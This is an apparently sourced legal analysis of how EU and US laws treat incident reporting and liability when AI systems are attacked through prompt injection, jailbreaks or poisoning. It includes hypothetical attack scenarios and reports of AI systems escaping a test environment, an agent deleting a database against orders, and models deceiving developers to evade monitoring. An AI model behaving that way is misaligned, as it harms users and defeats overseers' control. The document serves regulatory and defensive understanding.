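Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the public body that polices product rules, in the country where the incident occurred. High-risk systems include those that sort job applicants, score borrowers or dispatch ambulances, and those that act as safety components in products such as lifts. A serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four kinds of harm:

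- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or probably did. *Article 73*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy, also sets final deadlines, counted from the day the provider learns of the incident: two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that harms people across several countries, ten days for a death, and 15 days for anything else. A provider that doesn't know enough by then can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

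In September 2025 the European Commission, the Union's executive, published *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* for comment. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have issued one. The draft is a good indication of the Commission's thinking, but it is not binding. Companies have had little other guidance, and DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reports broad industry criticism that the definition's terms are vague.

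The Commission reads parts of the list narrowly. A breach of fundamental rights counts only if it interferes significantly with those rights on a large scale, as when a recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. On that reading, the insurance broker whose assistant sent one customer's file to a stranger would not have to report the disclosure under Article 73, even if the assistant were a high-risk system.

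It is also doubtful that anyone owes such a report yet. Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but the legislators postponed the article that determines which systems are high-risk. They also exempted high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed rules begin, unless the provider significantly changes the design afterwards. Together, these provisions suggest that no provider can owe an Article 73 report before December 2027. The legislators did not say so outright, so a cautious provider might report a serious incident anyway.

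### Whether a successful attack counts

The Act defines "serious incident" without mentioning attackers, and it does not define "incident" separately. A provider could therefore try to argue that a system has not malfunctioned if it worked normally until a criminal interfered with it.

The Commission's draft guidance leaves little room for that argument. The Commission acknowledges that "incident or malfunctioning" seems to describe two things, but advises against a strict distinction and treats "malfunctioning" as emphasis. A provider would not have to decide whether an attack was an incident or a malfunction before reporting it. The Commission also describes a malfunction broadly, as a failure to perform as intended or to meet the performance stated in the technical documentation. One of its examples is "unexpected system behaviour", which fairly describes an assistant that follows a stranger's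 hidden instructions.

The draft's test of causation leads to the same result. A malfunction causes harm if that harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. This matches the half of the mixed-incident test that concerns the weakness. The Commission does not ask what would have happened without the attacker, so the attacker's involvement makes no difference. Its examples of indirect harm also have another person between the system and the victim. In one, a doctor gives the wrong treatment because an AI system misread a scan.

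A provider could use one limit in the draft after a jailbreak. Causation counts only where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, not where the incident results from "wrong, unexpected use". (The draft has "and" between intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, but presumably means "or".) This limit concerns the system's users, so it should not affect indirect prompt injection or data poisoning, in which the user has done nothing wrong.

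For a jailbreak, the answer depends on what the provider could have foreseen. The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so a provider can hardly claim that jailbreaking itself was unexpected. It might have a better case if the user then used the system for a bizarre purpose that nobody had thought of.

The draft also refers to foreseeable misuse in its description of a malfunction, which covers how the system performs under such misuse as well as in normal use. This partly closes the loophole for developers who state very little about their products. If a recruiter's software gives top marks to any CV containing hidden instructions, the provider cannot easily reply that it only described how the software handles honest CVs.

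The provider makes the first judgement on these questions itself, which is the weakest point of the arrangement. In an American court, a maker that pleads unforeseeable misuse has to prove it. But a provider that privately decides a jailbreak was unforeseeable may never send a report, and the authority would then have to learn of the incident from the deployer, a victim or the press.

A provider that does report must also investigate the incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. It has to tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. The Commission lists software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files as changes to consider. This need not delay the repair of an injection flaw much, because the provider only has to inform the authorities, not wait for permission. It could send a short initial report and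 install a new filter, often the quickest remedy, the same day. Retraining a poisoned model raises a bigger problem, because investigators may need the old model and its data to find out what happened, so the provider should keep both.

The draft is least clear about critical infrastructure. Other Union laws already require operators of services such as power and water to report serious disruptions. In one passage, the Commission concludes that the AI Act therefore adds only a duty to report violations of fundamental rights by AI systems in those sectors. In another, it writes that an irreversible disruption reported under one of those laws should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act. A company whose grid software had been hijacked would have two days to decide whether to report the disruption under the AI Act, and would find it hard to follow both passages.

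### Reports about general-purpose models

Article 73 would probably not apply to any of the five incidents described earlier, even if all of the Act's rules were in force. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include a support chatbot, a programming tool, a general assistant, an office assistant or a bot that posts on Twitter. Another of the Act's duties, which covers models rather than finished systems, is more likely to apply.

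The Act presumes that a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that the leading models exceed. The provider of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

The Commission points out in the draft guidance that the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems. For models, the Commission relies on its own guidelines and on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the reporting rules, and Meta refused to sign.

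The Code's time limits resemble those for high-risk systems, but it adds one for serious cybersecurity breaches. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a provider has five days to report such a breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights. The provider must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

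The Code also calls for a root cause analysis, covering the inputs that led to the harmful output and any failure or circumvention of safeguards. A report on a jailbreak would therefore include both the attacker's method and the safeguard that failed, a combination that many incident databases do not record.

The five-day category might cover a campaign like the one in which spies used Claude Code to break into several organisations, depending on whether "cyberattack" means an attack on the model's developer, an attack carried out with the model, or both. The second reading seems more natural for a duty concerning the risks a model creates for society, but the Commission has not had to apply it in a published decision.

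In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI informed the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the AI Act required OpenAI to report the incident but that future incidents may not be reportable. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required the report.

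The doubt probably comes from the kind of harm, not from misuse, since no outsider had attacked OpenAI's models. A break-in at a company fits the Code's category of cybersecurity breaches well, but it is not obviously serious harm to property or a large-scale breach of fundamental rights. A provider that had not signed the Code might argue that it had to report only the harms in the Act.

According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the Union and what the companies had changed in response. In the same issue, Uuk summarises an open letter from campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament. They complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the Union to build the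 capacity to check these declarations.

### What a high-risk system has to withstand

Article 15 of the AI Act contains the main duty to prevent attacks from succeeding. It requires high-risk systems to be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack:

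- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, which manipulates ready-made components that the provider uses in training
- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

The third item on the list seems to cover prompt injection, although the list doesn't name it. The provider's measures must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, but the provider doesn't have to guarantee that every attack will fail. A regulator could use a comparison between products, such as FAR.AI's, to judge whether the measures are appropriate. It would be hard to call a safeguard appropriate if it failed against an attack that several competitors had stopped at a reasonable cost.

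The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits a stranger who plants instructions in an email better than it fits a customer who jailbreaks a product they are entitled to use. But a separate article requires providers of high-risk systems to manage the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the customer's attack is still covered. A provider that discovers its system does not comply must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.

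The preamble to the 2026 regulation treats susceptibility to attack as a property of the product, listing "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" among the risks inherent to AI systems, alongside bias and poor accuracy. Under this part of the law, a successful attack is evidence about the system, regardless of the attacker's culpability.

However, none of this applies until December 2027 at the earliest, and a system already on the market by then is exempt from Article 15 as long as its design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The delay is awkward for a security rule because attackers often know old designs best.

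### A ban that applies to both the provider and the user

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers ordinary AI systems as well as high-risk ones, and its rules on who is responsible when a user gets past a safeguard are the most detailed in EU law.

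A deployer who sets out to make such images with a system breaks the ban. People whose use is purely personal and non-professional are not deployers, but criminal law may apply to anyone. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system for making such images. It can also break the ban with a system meant for something else if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result that does not require significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against them.

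The legislators expect providers to consider foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable ways to bypass those safeguards. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report to them. The measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

**Example – the same image from three systems**

A marketing agency uses three image generators to make fake intimate pictures of a rival's employee.

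The first generator refuses direct requests but complies when a user adds a well-known phrase. Its provider has received complaints about the phrase for months and has done nothing. The agency and the provider have both broken the ban.

The second has safeguards as good as any on the market. The agency gets past them with a new technique, which the provider blocks as soon as it finds out. Only the agency has clearly broken the ban.

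The third is an open-weight model whose safeguards the agency removed by retraining it extensively. The agency has broken the ban, but the provider probably has not, because the agency had to make a significant technical modification.

The provider of the open-weight model must still respond to reports of circumvention, but only as far as is reasonable given how it released the model, and the legislators specifically mention open-source releases. This concession is sensible for models that nobody can withdraw, but it gives the lighter duty of repair to providers whose models have the least durable safeguards. Much will depend on how regulators interpret "significant". Fine-tuning used to require expertise, and the word would describe it less well if anyone could do it with a few clicks.

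These rules cover only two kinds of material. The Act has no equivalent list of who must do what when a jailbreak produces malicious software or a fraudulent letter.

### Vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting

The Cyber Resilience Act fills part of the gap left by the delay to Article 15. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect the security of their products. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of either, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a repair becomes available.

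The manufacturer sends all of this through one online platform to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of the country where it has its main establishment. ENISA, the Union's cybersecurity agency, normally receives it at the same time, and the CSIRT shares it with its counterparts wherever the product is on sale. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, what they can do about it.

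ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a malicious actor is known to be exploiting. The duty to report therefore arises only when there is both misuse by an attacker and a weakness in the product. The discovery of EchoLeak would not have triggered a report, because the only people known to have exploited that flaw were researchers acting in good faith, though a flaw can receive a CVE number without any known malicious exploitation.

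Unlike Article 15, the reporting duty covers products that were on the market before it began. The Act applies only to software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. An online service counts if the manufacturer designed it as part of such a product and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The Act therefore probably covers an assistant installed on a phone, including the part that runs on the manufacturer's servers. A chatbot available only through a website is probably outside the Act, though other Union rules on network security may apply to the company that runs it. Medical devices and cars have their own rules, and free software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.

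The Act is less clear about which attacks on an AI product reveal a "vulnerability". It defines the term as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, which is broad enough to cover a weakness that lets a prompt injection steal data. A jailbreak that only makes a chatbot write something offensive hardly affects the product's security, and most companies' bug bounties would not accept it. The hard cases lie between these two. For example, a jailbroken coding assistant may help an attacker break into a computer system, but that system belongs to someone other than the assistant's manufacturer.

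From December 2027 manufacturers will also have to repair vulnerabilities without delay and provide security updates, usually for at least five years. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements will also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, so companies won't have to prove the same thing twice. According to the Act's preamble, manufacturers of high-risk systems should consider data poisoning and other attacks specific to AI in their assessment, as well as conventional flaws such as weak passwords.

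### Who pays

The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. Member states have to put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive, which still applies to products that reached the market before that date.

The new directive counts software as a product, which lawyers had disputed under the old one. Its preamble mentions AI systems and software that people use as an online service, so OpenAI's argument in San Francisco that ChatGPT is a service would be of little use against a claim under the new directive. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

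A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its reasonably foreseeable use and any safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements, among other things. The injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. But a court presumes the defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, so a breach of Article 15 could help the injured person prove a defect once that article applies. A court can also ease the burden of proof where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

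The Directive is unusually clear about attackers. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a third party's act also helped cause the damage. The preamble gives the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability in a product. The rule dates from 1985, but the example is new and makes clear that the rule applies to hackers too.

The manufacturer can try to recover some of the money from the attacker, but it bears the risk, which would otherwise fall on the victim, that the attacker is penniless or unknown. There is a good argument for this, because the company can repair the product and spread the cost over all its customers, while the victim can do neither. Manufacturers could fairly object that they pay in full for harm that somebody else intended. Under the Directive, though, a vulnerability makes a product defective only if it leaves the product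 less safe than the public is entitled to expect, so a company with excellent defences might owe nothing after a truly novel attack.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence would be difficult to use for prompt injection, which has been publicly known since 2022. It might be more useful against a claim over a backdoor that no known test could have found.

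Unlike an attacker's fault, the injured person's own fault can reduce the compensation or rule it out. The preamble gives the example of somebody who negligently fails to install an update. A company facing a claim like the Raines' could therefore point to the user's conduct, but it could not rely on a clause in its terms of use excluding its liability.

The Directive's biggest limits are on the kinds of damage it covers. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised harm to mental health. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally, and damage to property other than the defective product itself and anything used only for work. Only individuals can claim. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability on their own. The preamble also distinguishes leaked data from destroyed data, and the Directive does not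 cover leaks.

Those exclusions rule out most of the harm in the cases described earlier. The Directive would not cover a stolen Instagram username, a leaked customer file, or the payment a firm lost when its poisoned AI accounts assistant changed a supplier's bank details. It offers generous protection to victims of attacks that injure people or damage their belongings, but attackers who use AI mostly steal data and money.

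Victims of a data leak can turn instead to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's privacy law, which entitles people to compensation, including for distress, from an organisation that broke its rules. In a 2023 case about hackers who stole records from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Union's Court of Justice held that an organisation is not excused merely because a third party carried out the attack, but must prove that it was in no way responsible for the event. The court also held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate.

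In 2025, the Commission withdrew its proposal for a further directive on liability for careless use of AI, so negligence claims still depend on each country's law. Consumer organisations can now bring collective actions for victims of breaches of the AI Act, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for businesses.

### One attack under all three laws

**Example – hidden text in an emergency message**

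In 2028 a fire service in Belgium starts using a new AI system that reads emergency messages from the public and ranks them by urgency. A German software company built it on an American developer's general-purpose model, and the fire service runs the system on its own computers.

A stranger sends a message containing hidden instructions, and the system ranks genuine calls from one district low. A fire engine sets off 40 minutes late. A resident suffers serious burns and loses a house and a laptop full of family photographs. The fire service loses a vehicle.

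The system is high-risk because it helps dispatch emergency services. This was an indirect prompt injection because the fire service's staff used the system as intended. Three organisations have something to report.

| Who reports | What | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire service, as deployer | The serious incident | The German company, then the Belgian market surveillance authority | Immediately, which the Commission's draft takes to mean within 24 hours |
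| German company, as provider under the AI Act | The serious incident | The Belgian market surveillance authority | Within 15 days, or ten if the resident dies |
| German company, as manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act | The exploited vulnerability | Germany's CSIRT and ENISA, through the shared platform | Within 24 hours, then 72 hours, with a final report 14 days after a repair is available |
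| American developer | The serious incident, if its model contributed | The AI Office | Within 15 days under the Code of Practice, or ten if the resident dies |

Under the draft, the fire service becomes responsible for the German company's report if it cannot reach the company within 24 hours. If the company had also developed the model, it would send its AI Act report to the AI Office, which now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

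None of the deadlines depends on finding the stranger or deciding how much blame the stranger deserves. The German company has to send its first warning about the vulnerability long before its report about the burns, and to a different country. For high-risk AI systems, the Cyber Resilience Act requires the market surveillance authorities to cooperate, as appropriate, with the CSIRTs and ENISA in supervising these vulnerability reports. An authority may therefore read the two accounts together, so the company's security team and lawyers should make sure the accounts are consistent.

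The repair also falls mainly to the German company. It could stop text in a message from affecting how the system ranks other people's calls, but it must tell the authorities before making changes that could hide the cause. The American developer can make its model harder to fool, but it doesn't control what the German company's program does with the answers.

The resident can claim from the German company for the injury, the house, the laptop and the cost of restoring the photographs. Suppose these losses total €600,000, and a court in a later dispute would assign 80% of the responsibility to the stranger. The company still owes the resident the full €600,000, but it can pursue the stranger for €480,000 if the stranger is found. The American developer may be liable alongside the company if its model counts as a defective component. The fire service cannot use the Directive to recover the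 cost of its vehicle, because it isn't an individual and used the vehicle only for work. It has to rely on its contract instead.

Suppose the hidden instructions had instead made the system send the stranger the names and addresses of 10,000 callers. The company would report the vulnerability to the CSIRT on the same timetable, but the AI Act would require a report only if the leak counted as a large-scale breach of fundamental rights. The fire service would have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority under the GDPR, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk. The callers would have no claim under the Product Liability Directive and would have to seek compensation under the GDPR, probably from the fire service, which chose the system but could not have repaired it.

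## United States law: which attacks a developer must report

The United States has no general law requiring companies to report attacks on AI systems, so perhaps nobody there would have to report the hidden text that delayed the fire engine, whereas several organisations in the European Union would. State breach-notification laws apply if an attacker accesses personal data, as in the Instagram takeovers. California, New York and Illinois also require developers of the most advanced models to report a short list of very serious events. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

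### California's four kinds of incident

California's law, known as SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. That is ten times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" involving its models to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, there are four kinds:

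- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm
- a loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

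A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

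The legislators exclude risks from information that people could get elsewhere in much the same form, from the federal government's lawful activity, and from other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

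The report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The law does not require the developer to explain how an attacker got in or which safeguard failed, whereas the European Union's Code of Practice calls for a root cause analysis. A developer still cannot avoid reporting a catastrophe by calling it misuse. In the introduction to SB 53, legislators name "both malicious uses and malfunctions" as sources of catastrophic risk, and the definition covers both.

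### What an attack would have to cause

SB 53 does not mention jailbreaks, and it does not require a developer to report even a universal jailbreak of a leading model unless a disaster follows.

The harm must actually have happened. If someone jailbreaks a model to get help with a nerve agent and is arrested before releasing it, the developer does not have to report the incident. The 24-hour rule doesn't change this, because it applies only to events that count as critical safety incidents.

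Except in cases involving weapons, the attacker's own involvement can also mean that an incident need not be reported. The clause on cyberattacks covers only those carried out without meaningful human oversight. It therefore excludes an attack by a hacker who uses a jailbroken model as an assistant and supervises its work, however much damage results. In the Claude Code espionage campaign, people made only a few important decisions, and lawyers could dispute whether that was meaningful oversight. The campaign would not have qualified anyway, because it took place before the law applied and there were no reports of deaths or of a billion dollars in damage. The limit makes sense in a law about models that act alone, but supervised attacks can harm victims just as much.

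In a jailbreak, the user evades the developer's control, and the model then does what the user wants. This weakens the argument that a jailbroken model is itself "evading the control" of its developer.

Prompt injection is harder to classify because SB 53 does not define "loss of control". One reading is that an agent that obeys a stranger's email is no longer under its user's control. The burns in the fire service example would then be reportable, because a single injury is enough for this kind of incident. However, the legislators listed loss of control separately from AI-enabled hacking, which suggests that they meant a model that acts on its own. A cautious developer would report the burns, though it could reasonably argue that the law does not require it to.

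Only the model's developer has to report, and it may know nothing about the incident. The law doesn't require the software company that built the assistant or the organisation that used it to report the incident or tell the developer about it. In the European Union, by contrast, a deployer must inform the provider.

Under SB 53, a developer has to report the theft or unauthorised modification of a model's weights only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a leading model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it under SB 53. An attacker who breaks in and edits the weights has clearly modified them without authority. It is an open question whether planting poisoned web pages also counts as an "unauthorised modification", because the developer itself changes the weights by training on the pages.

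Deception by the model is the only kind of incident that requires no harm. This category would cover a poisoned model if the backdoor made the model hide its actions from the developer's monitoring software, but not if the backdoor only changed the bank details on a payment.

**Example – one jailbreak and three crimes**

A technique that gets past all of a frontier model's refusals spreads online, and the developer learns that three criminals have used it.

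The first attacker wrote fake letters from a bank and took $3 million from pensioners. The second set the model to attack hospital networks, left it running unsupervised and caused $1.2 billion in property damage. The third got expert help with a chemical weapon, but police made an arrest before anyone was hurt.

Under SB 53, the developer has to report only the attack on the hospitals. All three criminals exploited the same weakness.

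If a large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) fails to report an incident, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, none of which goes to victims. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no penalty for them.

SB 53 does not directly require developers to repair weaknesses. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can penalise them for not following it. A developer that promises in its framework to repair serious jailbreaks within a week could therefore be penalised for missing the deadline, so developers can reduce their legal risk by promising less. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

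### New York's clause on "intervening human actors"

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts California's four kinds of incident and its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word.

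The main difference is the reporting deadline. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of deciding that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. The second starting point prevents a developer from delaying the report by continuing to investigate. The 24-hour limit for imminent danger is the same as California's.

The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 was quite different. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) used the term "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. It also had a rule for harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor", such as a criminal who jailbreaks a model. Such harm counted as the result of the developer's activities only if all of the following were true:

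- those activities were a substantial factor in the harm
- the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of them
- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

The bill as first introduced in the New York State Senate required only that the developer had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the person to inflict the harm. A model that gave a poisoner much better help than a search engine would have met that test even if no safeguard could have stopped it.

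The June version came closer than any of the three final laws to a legal test for mixed incidents. It allowed for both the attacker and the weakness as causes, and its last condition lent itself to the kind of comparison with safer products that FAR.AI has published. The second condition would have been the hardest to meet, because a developer can be almost certain that somebody will jailbreak its model and still deny that a massacre is a "probable" consequence.

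Dropping the clause had one advantage for reporting. Under the June version, a developer that reported a disaster caused by a criminal would have come close to admitting that it could have foreseen and prevented the harm. Under the final law, it has to accept only that its model materially contributed. The casualty threshold also fell from 100 people to more than 50, and frontier developers of any size must now report.

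But the legislature dropped much more than this clause. The June version required large developers to have appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and forbade them to release a model that posed such a risk. Developers also had to report four kinds of event, even if no critical harm occurred, when the event gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of such harm. These included the critical failure of a technical control and the unauthorised use of a model, and the chemical weapon case in the example would probably have qualified as both. The final law has no equivalent to these provisions, and it lowers the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million.

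One sentence from the June version survived almost unchanged. It lets a large developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) credits the governor with softening liability by letting companies point to third parties, but the June version already allowed this. The sentence does not excuse a developer from reporting. It leaves liability to be settled later, which is sensible if the state wants to hear about an incident within three days.

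### Audits in Illinois

Illinois adopted the same definitions in SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers of frontier models operate in all of them.

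| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary time limit | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a decision or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
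| Highest penalty for a large developer | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| First anonymised public summary | 2027 | 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

Illinois's main addition is an audit requirement. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor sees unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of it.

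However, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the audit to the section on frameworks and transparency, and the duty to report incidents is in another section. An auditor can check that a developer has a procedure for identifying critical safety incidents and follows it. Nobody has to check whether the developer left a particular attack unreported, though an auditor who found such an attack would presumably ask about it. The audit may be more useful for checking repairs, since an auditor can compare what a developer promised to do about jailbreaks with what it did.

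All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and publish only anonymised totals, so a business choosing between two models will not learn from these reports which one attackers have exploited.

### The Federal Trade Commission and the "tool"

Congress has not passed a similar law. President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, although experts say existing law may not cover agents that go wrong on their own.

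That leaves much of the work to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, its chair, Andrew Ferguson, objected to talk of AI agents as if they had wills of their own. He said that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" (quoted in Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). According to Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, Ferguson also said that where companies had described systems acting beyond human control, the audit trails later showed the systems following instructions. Reuters took him to mean developers who instruct agents. Hennis argues that the same logic applies to whoever gives the instruction, often an employee of the company that uses the agent.

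Ferguson's rule works well when somebody tells an agent to do something harmful, but badly for prompt injection, in which the agent receives one instruction from its user and another from a stranger. Taken literally, the rule would make the stranger responsible without accounting for the software company that let the stranger's text act as an instruction. In a jailbreak, it would make the user responsible without accounting for the safeguard that the user bypassed. Agents also don't always follow instructions. Replit's coding agent, for example, deleted a customer's database against orders.

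Ferguson has long been reluctant to blame developers for what their customers do. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that the agency was stretching its authority by punishing a developer because others might misuse a general tool. The FTC set the order aside by the end of 2025, noting that "almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses", according to Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence*. This is a good argument for a tool that works as intended, like the chatbot that drafts a fraudster's polite letter, but it doesn't address a tool whose developer promised a safeguard that then failed.

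Another of Ferguson's remarks in Austin could matter more for reporting. According to Hennis, he raised the possibility that the FTC could treat AI developers as it treats businesses that keep quiet about a data breach. This was a conference comment, not a rule. The FTC would find that approach easiest to apply where an attack exposes personal data, as a theft through EchoLeak would have done. A jailbreak that exposes nobody's data is hard to describe as a breach. Koenig (2026) reports in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* that Ferguson had told lawmakers in April that the agency shouldn't become an overarching regulator of AI.

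Five days after the Austin event, the FTC confirmed it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan writes that the inquiry also covers METR, which evaluates AI models, and reportedly focuses on safety controls for agents, the handling of consumers' data, and agents that escaped their test environments. In early October the FTC planned to seek information and testimony from executives at leading developers, according to Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*.

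Such requests may give the government information that no state law would have produced, including accounts of near misses. But they go only to companies the agency decides to investigate, and usually after something has gone wrong.

Zweifel-Keegan expects Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails to become an unofficial federal standard, under which companies keep permanent logs of who authorised each task and with what permissions and limits. When an incident involves both an attacker's misuse and a developer's failure, such logs would help to separate the two if they also recorded what the agent read. If a log held only the user's requests, an agent that followed an injected prompt would appear to have acted for no reason.

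Criminal law has the opposite gap. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies only when a person intentionally accesses a computer. Someone who uses a jailbreak or prompt injection to break in should meet that requirement, but if an agent breaks in and nobody meant it to, there may be no offender.

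### Reporting near misses, and reports from victims

Proposals to widen reporting differ in how serious an event must be and who may report it. The June 2025 version of New York's law would have required developers to report near misses. Another option is to let users and victims report. All three states already allow this, but only for critical safety incidents, which do not include the theft of a single Instagram account. The agencies must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's.

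The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a bill by Illinois representative Daniel Didech, goes further. It would set up a channel for large chatbot providers, frontier developers and the public to report safety incidents, and would require child protection plans. A law with that focus is more likely to cover a case like the Raines' than one with a threshold of 50 casualties.

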